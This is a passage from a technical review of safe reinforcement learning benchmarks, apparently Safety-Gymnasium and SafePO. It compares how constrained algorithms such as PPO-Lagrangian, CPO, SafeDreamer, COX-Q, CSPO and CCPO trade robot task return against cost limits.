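Ji and colleagues use discounted totals and allow each agent several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose two robots carry parts across a room, and each has an expected cost limit of 25. If one has an expected cost of 10 and the other 40, their average is 25, but the pair has not solved the problem because the second robot is over its limit. The first robot's unused 15 can't be transferred to the second. The first robot may still be able to reduce the second robot's cost, for example by moving out of the way, since one agent's action can change the state in which another agent incurs its cost.

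In the simplest multi-agent tasks, several agents control different parts of one running body. Ant can have one agent for the front legs and another for the back legs, two agents that each control a diagonal pair, or a separate agent for each leg. The task names show how the joints are divided. In 2x4Ant, two agents control four joints each, and in 9|8Humanoid, one agent controls nine joints and the other controls eight. The tasks follow an earlier suite, multi-agent MuJoCo, which allows many ways of dividing a body. Ji and colleagues set speed limits for only eight of these divisions, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent*.

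These tasks test coordination more than separate safety limits. The speed limit applies to the whole body, so the agents controlling its parts break it together. The MultiGoal tasks, for several Points or several Ants, suit individual costs better because the robots can move separately and get in each other's way.

### Robot hands and a warehouse robot

Another group of tasks runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses a graphics processor to run many copies of a scene in parallel. The basic task has two simulated robot hands. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and then throw it to the left hand because the bases of the hands don't move. The agent receives 398 numbers at every step and controls 40 joints, compared with two controls for Point. The reward is close to 1 when the ball's position and orientation match the target, and shrinks toward 0 as the errors grow.

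The safety rule limits how far the fingers bend. In the Safety Joint version, one joint of the right forefinger can swing sideways by 20 degrees in either direction, but every step on which it goes beyond 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1. Safety Finger adds limits on two more joints, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees but have to stay between 22.5 and 67.5. A step incurs a cost of 1 whether one, two or all three joints are out of range.

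According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks* page, these limits exist because a policy that works well in simulation may seem ready for a real machine but control it so forcefully that it causes significant damage. As in the velocity tasks, the danger is to the robot itself, but the joint limits do not depend on a trained agent's performance.

FreightFranka, a robot for tasks inspired by automated warehouses, has to close a drawer or pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Its parts differ, so the agents that control them have different jobs, unlike the four agents that each control one leg of Ant. A single agent can also control the whole robot. Similarly, either one agent or several can control the hands.

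### Releases and maintenance

Safety-Gymnasium added its tasks over several releases, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*. Version 0.2.0 introduced the current speed limits, and 0.4.0 added Doggo, so earlier versions could not run all of OpenAI's original robots. Version 1.0.0 added the vision, multi-agent and Isaac Gym tasks. FormulaOne followed in 1.1.0 and FreightFranka in 1.2.0, which also updated the multi-agent tasks.

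The newest Safety-Gymnasium release on GitHub, where the team develops the code, is 1.2.0. Ji and colleagues published a later version, 1.2.1, on 24 August 2023 through PyPI, the index from which Python users normally install packages. PyPI had 13 versions of the package in both November 2024 and 2026.

According to the README, versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 are too large for PyPI and must be downloaded from GitHub. This is at least partly out of date, since PyPI lists 1.2.0 and 1.2.1, though not 1.1.0. In a recent quarter of 2026, neither 1.2.0 nor 1.2.1 reached 3 percent of PyPI downloads of Ji and colleagues' package, while version 1.0.0 accounted for 43 percent and version 0.4.1 for about 25 percent. These figures include downloads by automated test systems, but they suggest that most installations lack FormulaOne and FreightFranka, and that more than half also lack the vision and multi-agent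 tasks because they use a version older than 1.0.0. Two papers that name Safety-Gymnasium may therefore have used noticeably different software.

According to its README, Safety-Gymnasium requires Python 3.8 or later but does not support 3.11 because of a conflict with pygame, a graphics package, so only 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10 are clearly supported. Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026) requires Python 3.10 or later, but the last Gymnasium upgrade listed in Safety-Gymnasium's release notes is to 0.28.1. Safety-Gymnasium replaced Safety Gym because of an ageing dependency, and its own dependencies are now ageing too, though it is still much easier to install.

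Some work on the code continued after the last release. The latest change Ecosyste.ms recorded was on 27 February 2025. It counted 7 open issues that May, and a later count that year found 10. Of the 22 open and closed issues in the later record, 16 were labelled as questions and 3 as bugs.

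## The 2023 comparison of safe reinforcement learning algorithms

Along with Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and published results for 54 environments. They kept the 2019 cost limit of 25, trained each algorithm with several random seeds, and averaged ten evaluation runs of the finished policies. Each algorithm used the same settings on every task, apart from larger networks for Ant and Doggo in the navigation tasks.

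The score tables cover 13 of the 16 algorithms, ten of which enforce a cost limit. They list raw and normalised scores, with return normalised by dividing by PPO's return and cost by dividing by the limit. They don't include margins of error. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* has results with margins of error for 14 of the same tasks. OmniSafe comes from the same research group, so this isn't an independent replication, but a second set of runs helps show which results are stable.

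### What FOCOPS, CUP, PCPO and RCPO add

Eight of the constrained algorithms control a single agent. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were in the 2019 experiment, and CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. The other four work as follows:

- RCPO subtracts the weighted cost from the reward itself, so that one value network predicts both together. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adjust the weight more slowly than the policy.
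- PCPO takes an ordinary TRPO step and then moves to the nearest policy that it predicts will meet the limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced it.
- CUP also improves the policy first and corrects it afterwards, but it uses ordinary gradient steps and avoids PCPO's approximations, according to *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*.
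- FOCOPS works out how probable each action should be in the best permitted new policy, then trains the network to match. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, designed it to avoid two of CPO's sources of error, the straight-line predictions and the approximate matrix inverse.

PCPO's two-stage update can give up some reward. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for CPO, PCPO first steps to (1, 0), which raises the cost by 0.8 when the limit allows an increase of only 0.2. It then moves to the nearest point that meets the limit, (0.52, −0.36), where the return is 0.52 higher than at the start. CPO's step raises the return by 0.75 for the same increase in cost. This may help explain why PCPO had a lower return than CPO on all six velocity tasks in 2023. Yang and colleagues had reported that PCPO earned about 15 percent more reward than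 earlier methods on their own four tasks.

### Speed limits

The table shows the return and then the cost of each single-agent algorithm on one velocity task and three navigation tasks.

| Algorithm | Ant velocity | CarGoal1 | CarGoal2 | DoggoGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,900 / 944 | 32.6 / 58.9 | 31.6 / 215.7 | 42.0 / 123.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,222 / 5.4 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 0.6 / 16.8 | 0.1 / 0 |
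| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,157 / 3.6 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 3.3 / 47.2 | 0.0 / 0 |
| CPPO-PID | 3,071 / 10.2 | 1.0 / 61.7 | 0.1 / 23.1 | 0.1 / 0 |
| RCPO | 3,087 / 14.1 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 2.6 / 25.5 | 0.1 / 0 |
| CPO | 3,117 / 14.1 | 26.2 / 40.7 | 3.6 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 0 |
| PCPO | 2,276 / 10.2 | 20.6 / 35.4 | 1.8 / 57.8 | 0.1 / 0 |
| CUP | 3,297 / 23.6 | 6.4 / 15.7 | 2.5 / 125.8 | 0.3 / 3.3 |
| FOCOPS | 3,291 / 15.1 | 17.6 / 23.2 | 3.3 / 23.0 | 0.1 / 0 |

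In the Ant task, PPO broke the speed limit on about 944 of every 1,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian broke it on about 5 and earned 55 percent of PPO's return. Across the six velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian had 98 percent less cost and 45 percent less return than PPO, which agrees with their tables.

Most of that loss was probably unavoidable, because the speed limits are half of PPO's top speed. Under HalfCheetah's reward rule, running exactly at the limit of 3.21 for 1,000 steps would earn slightly less than 3,210. PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,025 with a cost of zero. CPPO-PID's 3,337, with a cost of 1, is higher than these rules seem to allow, so that entry may be an error or come from a run with a different speed limit.

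Ji and colleagues also write that all the constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks. Their table has four exceptions among the 48 combinations of algorithm and task. TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25.2 on HalfCheetah and 59.9 on Humanoid, and on Swimmer PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 27.7 and FOCOPS 32.6. The claim holds only if we average each algorithm's cost over all six tasks, which gives 24.4 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But then a low cost on Ant offsets a high cost on Humanoid, even though each task has its own limit.

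OmniSafe has almost the same cost for TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, 59.6, with a standard deviation of 117. Four runs with a cost of about 1 and a fifth with about 294 would produce that mean and standard deviation. TRPO-Lagrangian may therefore usually obey the speed limit on Humanoid and occasionally fail badly.

### Rooms with obstacles

The constrained algorithms exceeded the limit much more often in navigation, with violations in 87 of 160 combinations of algorithm and task at level 1, compared with 4 of 48 on the velocity tasks. Of the 20 level 1 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the fewest, 6, followed by CUP on 9, CPPO-PID and PCPO on 11 each, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 12 each, and RCPO and FOCOPS on 13 each.

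A reasonable compromise was still possible on CarGoal1. Of the algorithms that stayed within the limit, RCPO had the highest return, 18.5, or 57 percent of PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 27.5 but exceeded the limit by 2.3. It ranks below RCPO if the limit is applied strictly, although an average of ten evaluation runs could easily be off by that much.

At level 2, algorithms that stayed within the cost limit earned very little return. On CarGoal2, PPO earned 31.6 at a cost of 216, while FOCOPS, the best algorithm within the limit, earned 3.3 at a cost of 23. In the PointGoal1 example, one trip to the goal earned 2.3. At that rate, FOCOPS reached one or two goals per episode and PPO about 14. FOCOPS may have stayed within the limit partly by luck, since it exceeded the limit in OmniSafe's runs of the same task, with a return of 2.1 and a cost of 31.6.

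On DoggoGoal2, every constrained algorithm easily met the limit, but none earned a return above 0.3, compared with PPO's 42. These agents had learned to avoid hazards by hardly moving. On CarButton2, only TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit, and its return was −2.2, which means that overall the robot moved away from the buttons it was supposed to press.

Scores on the navigation tasks also vary a lot between sets of runs. In the SafePO results, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarButton1 was 11.9, less than half the limit. In OmniSafe's results it was 55.5, more than twice the limit, with a standard deviation of 90. A difference of a few points between two algorithms on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

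### CPPO-PID and oscillation

Ji and colleagues conclude that PID control reduces oscillation and improves safety. They report that CPPO-PID received about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian during training and was far over the limit for less of that time.

The final scores on CarGoal1 don't fit this description. CPPO-PID had a return of 1.0 and a cost of 61.7, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 14.6 and a cost of 9.8. CPPO-PID gave up nearly all of the return and still incurred slightly more cost than unconstrained PPO, which had a cost of 58.9. CPPO-PID also exceeded the cost limit on nearly twice as many level 1 navigation tasks as PPO-Lagrangian, though it met the limit on all six velocity tasks.

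Both observations could be right, because an algorithm's cost can be consistent and still exceed the limit. In OmniSafe's runs on CarGoal1, CPPO-PID had an average cost of 30.7, above the limit, with a standard deviation of 7.5. PPO-Lagrangian's average of 21.7 was within the limit, but its standard deviation was 32. OmniSafe's *Case Study* likewise found that CPPO-PID had much smaller extremes of cost than PPO-Lagrangian over four tasks and five seeds. The cost of 61.7 was probably an unlucky result, but the second set of runs doesn't show that PID control made the finished policy safer on CarGoal1.

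SafePO used the same PID gains on every task (0.1 for the proportional term and 0.01 each for the integral and derivative terms). Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, so larger gains might have worked better.

### Agents that outscore PPO

On PointCircle2, PPO had a return of 54, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 83 at a cost of only 6.6. A cost limit only rules out policies, so it can't raise the highest possible return. The policy that TRPO-Lagrangian found was also available to PPO, but PPO didn't find it.

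It isn't clear why PPO missed it. PPO might have got stuck at slow laps, and a different kind of update might have avoided this. Four of the five algorithms with high returns on this task (TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO and PCPO) use updates related to TRPO's. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and FOCOPS, which make small gradient steps as PPO does, all earned about 42. But the fifth algorithm with a high return, CPPO-PID, is built on PPO and earned 84.

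On all four Circle tasks with Point or Car, the algorithms fall into the same two groups, and one group's returns are roughly twice the other's. The same split doesn't appear with Ant, Doggo or Racecar. A gap this regular might also come from running the two groups on different versions of the task or the robots. Ji and colleagues don't explain it.

PPO's return is a poor estimate of the best possible return. An agent with a normalised return of 0.8 may have lost a fifth of the best possible return, or much more if PPO did badly. The averages still give too much weight to tasks on which PPO did badly. On PointPush1, PPO's return was 0.82 and RCPO's was 4.35, which gives RCPO a normalised return of 5.3. That one task raises RCPO's average over the 20 level 1 tasks from 0.55 to 0.78. Dividing by the highest return that any unconstrained algorithm achieves on the task would be safer, though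 it would take more computation.

### Three versions of CPO

To check SafePO's code, Ji and colleagues compared some of its algorithms with other implementations. For CPO, they used OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents (the code behind the 2019 baselines) and RL-Safety-Algorithms, another public library. The table gives CPO's cost as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Code for CPO | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarButton1 |
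|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 1.99 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 2.05 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 3.30 |

On CarGoal1, CPO's cost ranged from about 31 to 62 depending on the implementation, and its return ranged from 46 to 94 percent of PPO's. With SafePO's version, CPO had the seventh-lowest cost of the eight constrained algorithms. It would have ranked sixth, ahead of PCPO, with RL-Safety-Algorithms' version, and last with OpenAI's.

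Whether FOCOPS stayed within the cost limit on CarGoal1 depended on the implementation. SafePO's version had a cost of 0.93 times the limit, while the original implementation had a higher return but a cost of 2.45 times the limit. Implementations of the same published formulas can differ in network size, batch size or how they scale their estimates, and any of these differences can affect the score.

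Ji and colleagues judged SafePO to be at least as good as the other implementations, partly by dividing each one's average return by its average cost. That ratio doesn't suit a constrained problem, because it rises as cost falls even when the agent has already met the limit. On CarGoal1, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.52 and a cost of 0.52 times the limit, while SafePO's had a return of 0.43 and a cost of 0.39 times the limit. Both met the limit, so OpenAI's version is better because its return is higher, but SafePO's has the higher ratio. OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, while SafePO's exceeded it on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

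### Several agents in one body

The two constrained multi-agent algorithms are MAPPO-Lagrangian, which extends PPO-Lagrangian to several agents, and MACPO, which extends CPO. MACPO updates the agents one at a time, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the others.

When two agents each controlled three joints of a HalfCheetah, unconstrained MAPPO had a return of 5,058 and a cost of 976. MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 0.3, with a return of 1,751. MACPO had a return of 2,470, but its cost of 32 was over the limit.

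MACPO exceeded the cost limit on four of the eight multi-agent tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one, a Swimmer controlled by two agents, where its cost was 59.7. The normalised table omits this task, so MAPPO-Lagrangian appears there to stay within the limit on every task. In theory, MACPO keeps every agent within its limits at each update. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that sampling error, local approximations and short line searches weaken this guarantee in practice, much as they do for CPO.

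MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was below 1 on six of the eight tasks, far under the limit of 25, possibly because of its settings. SafePO lists a learning rate of 0.78 for the algorithm's multiplier, with plain gradient steps. If the program applies that rate to the raw cost, a batch whose cost is 35 over the limit adds about 27 to the multiplier, whereas the single-agent algorithms' Adam steps add about 0.035. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, lists 0.78 as the multiplier's coefficient and 0.001 as its learning rate, so SafePO may be using 0.78 for a different purpose.

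### CPO and the Lagrangian methods since 2019

Ray and colleagues found in 2019 that the Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit and that CPO exceeded it by a wide margin. Both suites include the same nine level 1 tasks: Goal, Button and Push, each with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. The table applies the 2019 normalisation formulas to the 2023 scores on those tasks to give a rough comparison. Each cell shows normalised return, then normalised violation.

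| Algorithm | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.08 |

The Lagrangian methods barely changed, but CPO's violation fell by almost 90 percent and its return fell by about a third. CPO's average return of 0.62 depends heavily on PointPush1, where PPO's return was very low. Without that task, CPO averages 0.42 and TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.48. TRPO-Lagrangian still looks better than CPO, but by much less than in 2019, and PPO-Lagrangian no longer has a clear advantage over CPO on this measure.

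Much of the change seems to come from the code. On the four navigation tasks in the implementation check, CPO's normalised violation averages about 0.7 with OpenAI's code and 0.2 with SafePO's. The 2019 verdict on CPO therefore partly reflected the implementation used. But CPO still exceeded the limit on all four tasks with all three libraries.

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for CPO's failure to stay within the cost limit. FOCOPS removes two of the three sources of error that Zhang and colleagues identify in CPO, leaving only the error from using a limited sample of experience. It still exceeded the limit on 13 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, one more than CPO. Removing those two errors was evidently not enough to keep FOCOPS within the limit, although the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because FOCOPS also sets its weight on cost differently.

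The 2023 results also partly support the 2017 finding that CPO keeps its cost steadier than a Lagrangian method does. According to the SafePO documentation, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely during training, while CPO's varied less but averaged higher and exceeded the limit more often. A steadier cost would be useful on a real machine only if it stayed below the limit.

Results for Doggo improved somewhat. In 2019, no algorithm taught it to walk while keeping its cost within the limit. In 2023, CPO had a return of 12.7 on DoggoGoal1, 30 percent of PPO's, and a cost of 12.4, half the limit. On DoggoCircle1, where the walls never move, PPO-Lagrangian kept 77 percent of PPO's return and cut the cost from 829 to 11.5. An agent can therefore learn to walk while staying within a cost limit, at least when the unsafe areas are in the same place in every episode.

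## World models and newer algorithms on the same tasks

Ray and colleagues expected that agents would keep having accidents during training if they discarded old experience. They suggested trying agents with a memory or a model of their environment, and researchers have since tried both. Other newer algorithms still discard old experience but change how the policy update handles cost.

### Rehearsing in a learned simulator

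A world model is a neural network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost from the current situation and an action. The agent trains it on stored experience and then uses it as a simulator, where it can drive through any number of imagined hazards. The agent still needs some accidents in the benchmark environment itself, because the network can't otherwise learn which observations come with a cost, but it can train on each one many times.

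*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (Yarden As and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns from camera images. LAMBDA adds a Lagrangian penalty to Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy inside a world model, and uses Bayesian methods to consider several plausible world models instead of relying on one. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), Huang, Ji and colleagues built on the third version of Dreamer instead of the first. They thought LAMBDA still incurred cost because it misjudged how safe the agent was, either at the current step or a few steps ahead.

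### How SafeDreamer chooses an action

SafeDreamer compresses the camera images into a code of 48 variables, each with 48 possible values. The model predicts the next code from the current one, a running memory of the episode and a proposed action. Further networks turn the result into predicted images, reward and cost. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match what happened in stored sequences of 16 steps.

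The basic version of SafeDreamer then plans before every action. It draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions, runs each one through the world model and adds up the predicted reward and cost. A sequence passes if

**(predicted cost over the plan / length of the plan) × length of the episode < cost limit**.

With 1,000 steps in an episode and a cost limit of 2, a 15-step plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03, so a plan with a 5 percent chance of one unsafe step fails.

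If enough sequences pass, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted reward. If too few pass, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, much as CPO does when it can't get back under the limit in one step. It then draws 500 new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution, and the planner starts again.

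The planner looks only 60 steps ahead (15 actions, each repeated for four steps), so a plan can pass the test even if it ends with the robot heading straight for a hazard. A second version, the Lagrangian planner, applies the same test but ranks the passing plans by reward minus λ times an estimate of long-run cost, including likely costs after the plan ends. It sets λ with the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, using the costs of real episodes.

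Running 3,000 imagined sequences for every action may be too slow for a real robot. The third version therefore trains a policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrangian penalty on their cost, and the policy then acts without planning. Of the three versions, this one works most like LAMBDA.

### SafeDreamer's results

Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer from images on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. They ran each experiment five times for 2 million steps, a fifth of what Ray and colleagues had used for Point and Car. They set the cost limit at 2 instead of 25. A limit of zero could have ruled out every plan, because the model predicts a tiny cost even in safe places.

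Averaged over the five tasks, the background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 percent less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while keeping cost close to zero. It lost more reward on FormulaOne, one of the vision tasks for which Ji and colleagues had published no scores. At level 1, SafeDreamer's return was 21 percent lower than DreamerV3's (25.3 versus 32.2), and its cost was 99 percent lower (0.43 versus 56.4).

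The comparison with LAMBDA may make SafeDreamer look somewhat better than it is. Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's limit from 25 to 2 so that both agents had the same target, but LAMBDA's other settings may have suited the old limit better. They also gave the agents both forward and rear cameras, which makes hazards easier to keep in view.

No version of SafeDreamer was best on every task. On PointButton1, which has moving obstacles called gremlins, the basic planner earned more reward than the background version, perhaps because it could predict the gremlins' movements while acting. On PointPush1, the background version learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly. The planners had difficulty finding this strategy, probably because its reward comes after their plans end.

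Another baseline planned with the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect, but it still had trouble staying safe on PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline not estimating cost beyond the end of its plan, although it also considered only 150 action sequences per round.

The agent does worse when its world model is inaccurate. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reproduce the camera images, the cost on PointGoal1 no longer fell. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor seemed to help, probably because such steps are rare in the stored experience.

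### COX-Q: exploring from stored experience

Off-policy algorithms also reuse experience, but without learning a world model. They store each step in a buffer and continue to train on it long after the policy that produced it has changed, so they need fewer new steps. However, they tend to underestimate cost, because the agent favours actions with a low predicted cost, and when predictions are uncertain, the lowest ones are often too low. The agent can therefore exceed the cost limit while its predictions are still below it.

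Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present the algorithm COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. It trains five networks to predict reward and five to predict cost, and each predicts a range of possible totals instead of one average. In navigation tasks, COX-Q updates its policy using a pessimistic cost estimate from the upper part of the predicted cost range.

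COX-Q also controls how the agent explores. An earlier method, optimistic exploration, shifts each action toward whatever might bring more reward, ignoring cost. COX-Q shortens the shift to keep the predicted cost within the limit. If the predicted cost is 2 below the limit and the full shift would add 5, the agent makes 40 percent of the shift. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the agent looks for a direction that improves reward without raising cost, and doesn't shift at all if the cost would still go up.

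Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with ten seeds on PointGoal2, PointButton2, CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. They made each time step 2.5 times longer, shortened episodes to 400 steps and set the cost limit at 10. This limit allows the same share of unsafe steps, 2.5 percent, as the usual limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. Returns are still hard to compare with earlier ones because the robot makes fewer decisions in the same simulated time.

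COX-Q's returns were at least as high as those of the other off-policy algorithms on all five tasks, and clearly higher on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its training and test costs both settled below the limit. The on-policy algorithms, which discard old experience, also kept their costs within the limit but had much lower returns.

The new exploration rule probably contributed little to these scores. When Li and colleagues removed it, results hardly changed on the navigation tasks they checked. Reward and cost conflicted on fewer than 10 percent of early exploration steps, and on fewer than 2 percent in PointPush1, so the rule was rarely needed. Most of the improvement came from the better predictions. The rule mattered more in the velocity tasks, where it kept training costs near the limit while other algorithms exceeded it on at least one task. It isn't clear how strict that limit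 was, because the paper gives it as 5 in the main text and 25 in an appendix.

COX-Q learns from stored experience, but it also exceeded the cost limit early in training on the navigation tasks, when it had collected too few unsafe steps and still underestimated cost. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, poor cost predictions are a bigger obstacle than poor exploration.

### CSPO: a penalty that depends on the slope

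Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, went back to algorithms that discard old experience and tried to fix the slow reaction of the Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian with an extra penalty that applies only while the cost is over the limit. The total weight on cost is

**λ + α · max(0, C(π) − d) / ‖∇C‖²**,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1 and ‖∇C‖ is the length of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy's weights.

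The formula is derived from the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit if the cost changed linearly. CSPO aims for a fraction α of that change, because a batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. For example, when the cost is 10 over the limit and α is 0.3, the extra weight is 0.75 if the squared length of the gradient is 4, but 3 if it is 1, because the same change in the policy then reduces the cost by less.

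The extra penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. This makes it similar to the proportional term in PID control, except that its strength adapts to the gradient. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to penalties that start only after a violation. Their penalty becomes a small bonus below the limit and levels off, so the agent gains little by becoming increasingly cautious.

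Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms at the usual cost limit of 25, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table gives return, then cost, on the four navigation tasks. Each figure averages the middle half of the results from the last fifth of training.

| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
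| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 0.5 / 25.8 |
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 0.9 / 33.3 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 1.4 / 24.0 | −1.4 / 32.7 |

CSPO had the highest return of any algorithm within the limit on all four tasks. The task names don't include the difficulty level, but the returns suggest level 1. On CarGoal2, a level 2 task, the best algorithm within the limit earned 3.3 in 2023.

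CSPO's lead is small, however. APPO, an earlier algorithm that adds a similar penalty without adjusting it to the gradient, had a return of 23.1 and a cost of 24.3 on PointGoal. The difference of 0.7 in return is within the margins of error, so most of the benefit may come from adding a penalty rather than from adjusting it. Belouadah and colleagues also chose α separately for navigation and velocity tasks. On HalfCheetah, one of the five velocity tasks, CSPO had a return of 2,008, while FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and also stayed within the cost limit.

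On CarButton, CSPO's return of 0.7 was less than a third of the return from reaching the goal once in the PointGoal1 example. CSPO ranked first mainly because the other algorithms had even lower returns or exceeded the limit.

CSPO's advantage is clearer in how quickly it gets back under the limit after exceeding it. On PointGoal, this took an average of 3.1 epochs, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. One epoch is 20,000 steps, so even the faster recovery took about 60 episodes. CSPO was also over the limit in fewer epochs on PointGoal, about 66 compared with 112. On PointButton, it was over the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian (104 epochs compared with 83), though it recovered faster each time.

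### CCPO: lowering risk at every conflict

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces the expected total cost with a measure of risk based on how soon the agent will become unsafe. In its simplest form, the measure is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first unsafe step and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a robot that will enter a hazard in 10 steps has a risk of about 0.90, and one that will enter in 100 steps has a risk of about 0.37. A robot that will never enter a hazard has a risk of zero. The full version also accounts for how serious the violation is.

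Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO) computes the policy change that would raise the return fastest and the one that would lower the risk fastest. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then adds the remainders, weighted so that neither dominates.

In the two-dimensional example used earlier for CPO, the reward gradient was (1, 0) and the cost gradient was (0.8, 0.6). If risk has the same gradient as cost, the direction that lowers it fastest is (−0.8, −0.6). Removing the part of each direction that conflicts with the other leaves (0.36, −0.48) for reward and (0, −0.6) for risk. A CCPO step of length 1 in the combined direction raises the return by 0.32 and lowers the cost by 0.32. CPO's step raised the return by 0.75 and the cost by 0.20, because the policy was still 0.20 below its limit. CCPO has no cost limit, so it gives up some return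 to lower the risk even when the policy is already fairly safe.

Hao and colleagues prove that such an update raises the return and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, but in practice both gradients are estimates from a batch.

CCPO was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The table gives the violation rate in percent, then the return, averaged over the last tenth of training. FRI is an off-policy algorithm that learns which states the robot can stay safe from.

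| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9 / 23.7 | 0.48 / 28.6 | 0.30 / 25.1 | 4.5 / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 26.1 / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5 / 19.3 | 48.5 / 25.8 | 3.3 / 21.9 | 17.6 / 3.3 |
| FRI | 4.8 / 18.1 | 6.6 / 30.7 | 8.3 / 10.1 | 83.6 / 25.9 |

CCPO's violation rate was below 0.5 percent on CarGoal and DoggoGoal, and its returns there were close to the best of any algorithm. On RacecarGoal it was the safest, but its returns were lower than CPO's and about half those of FRI, which almost always violated the constraint.

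These would be remarkable results, but Hao and colleagues don't define the violation rate or state the difficulty level, cost limit or number of training steps. The returns again suggest level 1, since no constrained algorithm earned more than 0.3 on DoggoGoal2 in 2023.

The violation rate is unlikely to be the share of unsafe steps, because CPO would then have spent about half of its time on PointGoal in hazards. It could be the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. In that case, CCPO's 0.48 percent would mean that the Car took an unsafe step in about one episode in 200, and the comparison would put CPO and PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, because they try only to keep their average cost under a limit. Or it could be the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. An algorithm that keeps its average cost right at the limit might exceed it in roughly half of its episodes,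 which would fit the rates of 46 to 50 percent for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal and CarGoal. CCPO looks safer under both definitions, but under the second, the episodes that don't count as violations could still include unsafe steps.

### Which of the 2019 failures remain

The four new algorithms can't be ranked against each other because the experiments differ too much. None of the three 2026 papers includes SafeDreamer in its comparison.

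| Algorithm | Levels | Cost limit | Seeds or runs | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 million |
| COX-Q | 1 and 2 | 10 in 400 longer steps | 10 | Not stated for navigation |
| CSPO | Probably 1 | 25 | 5 | 10 million |
| CCPO | Probably 1 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated |

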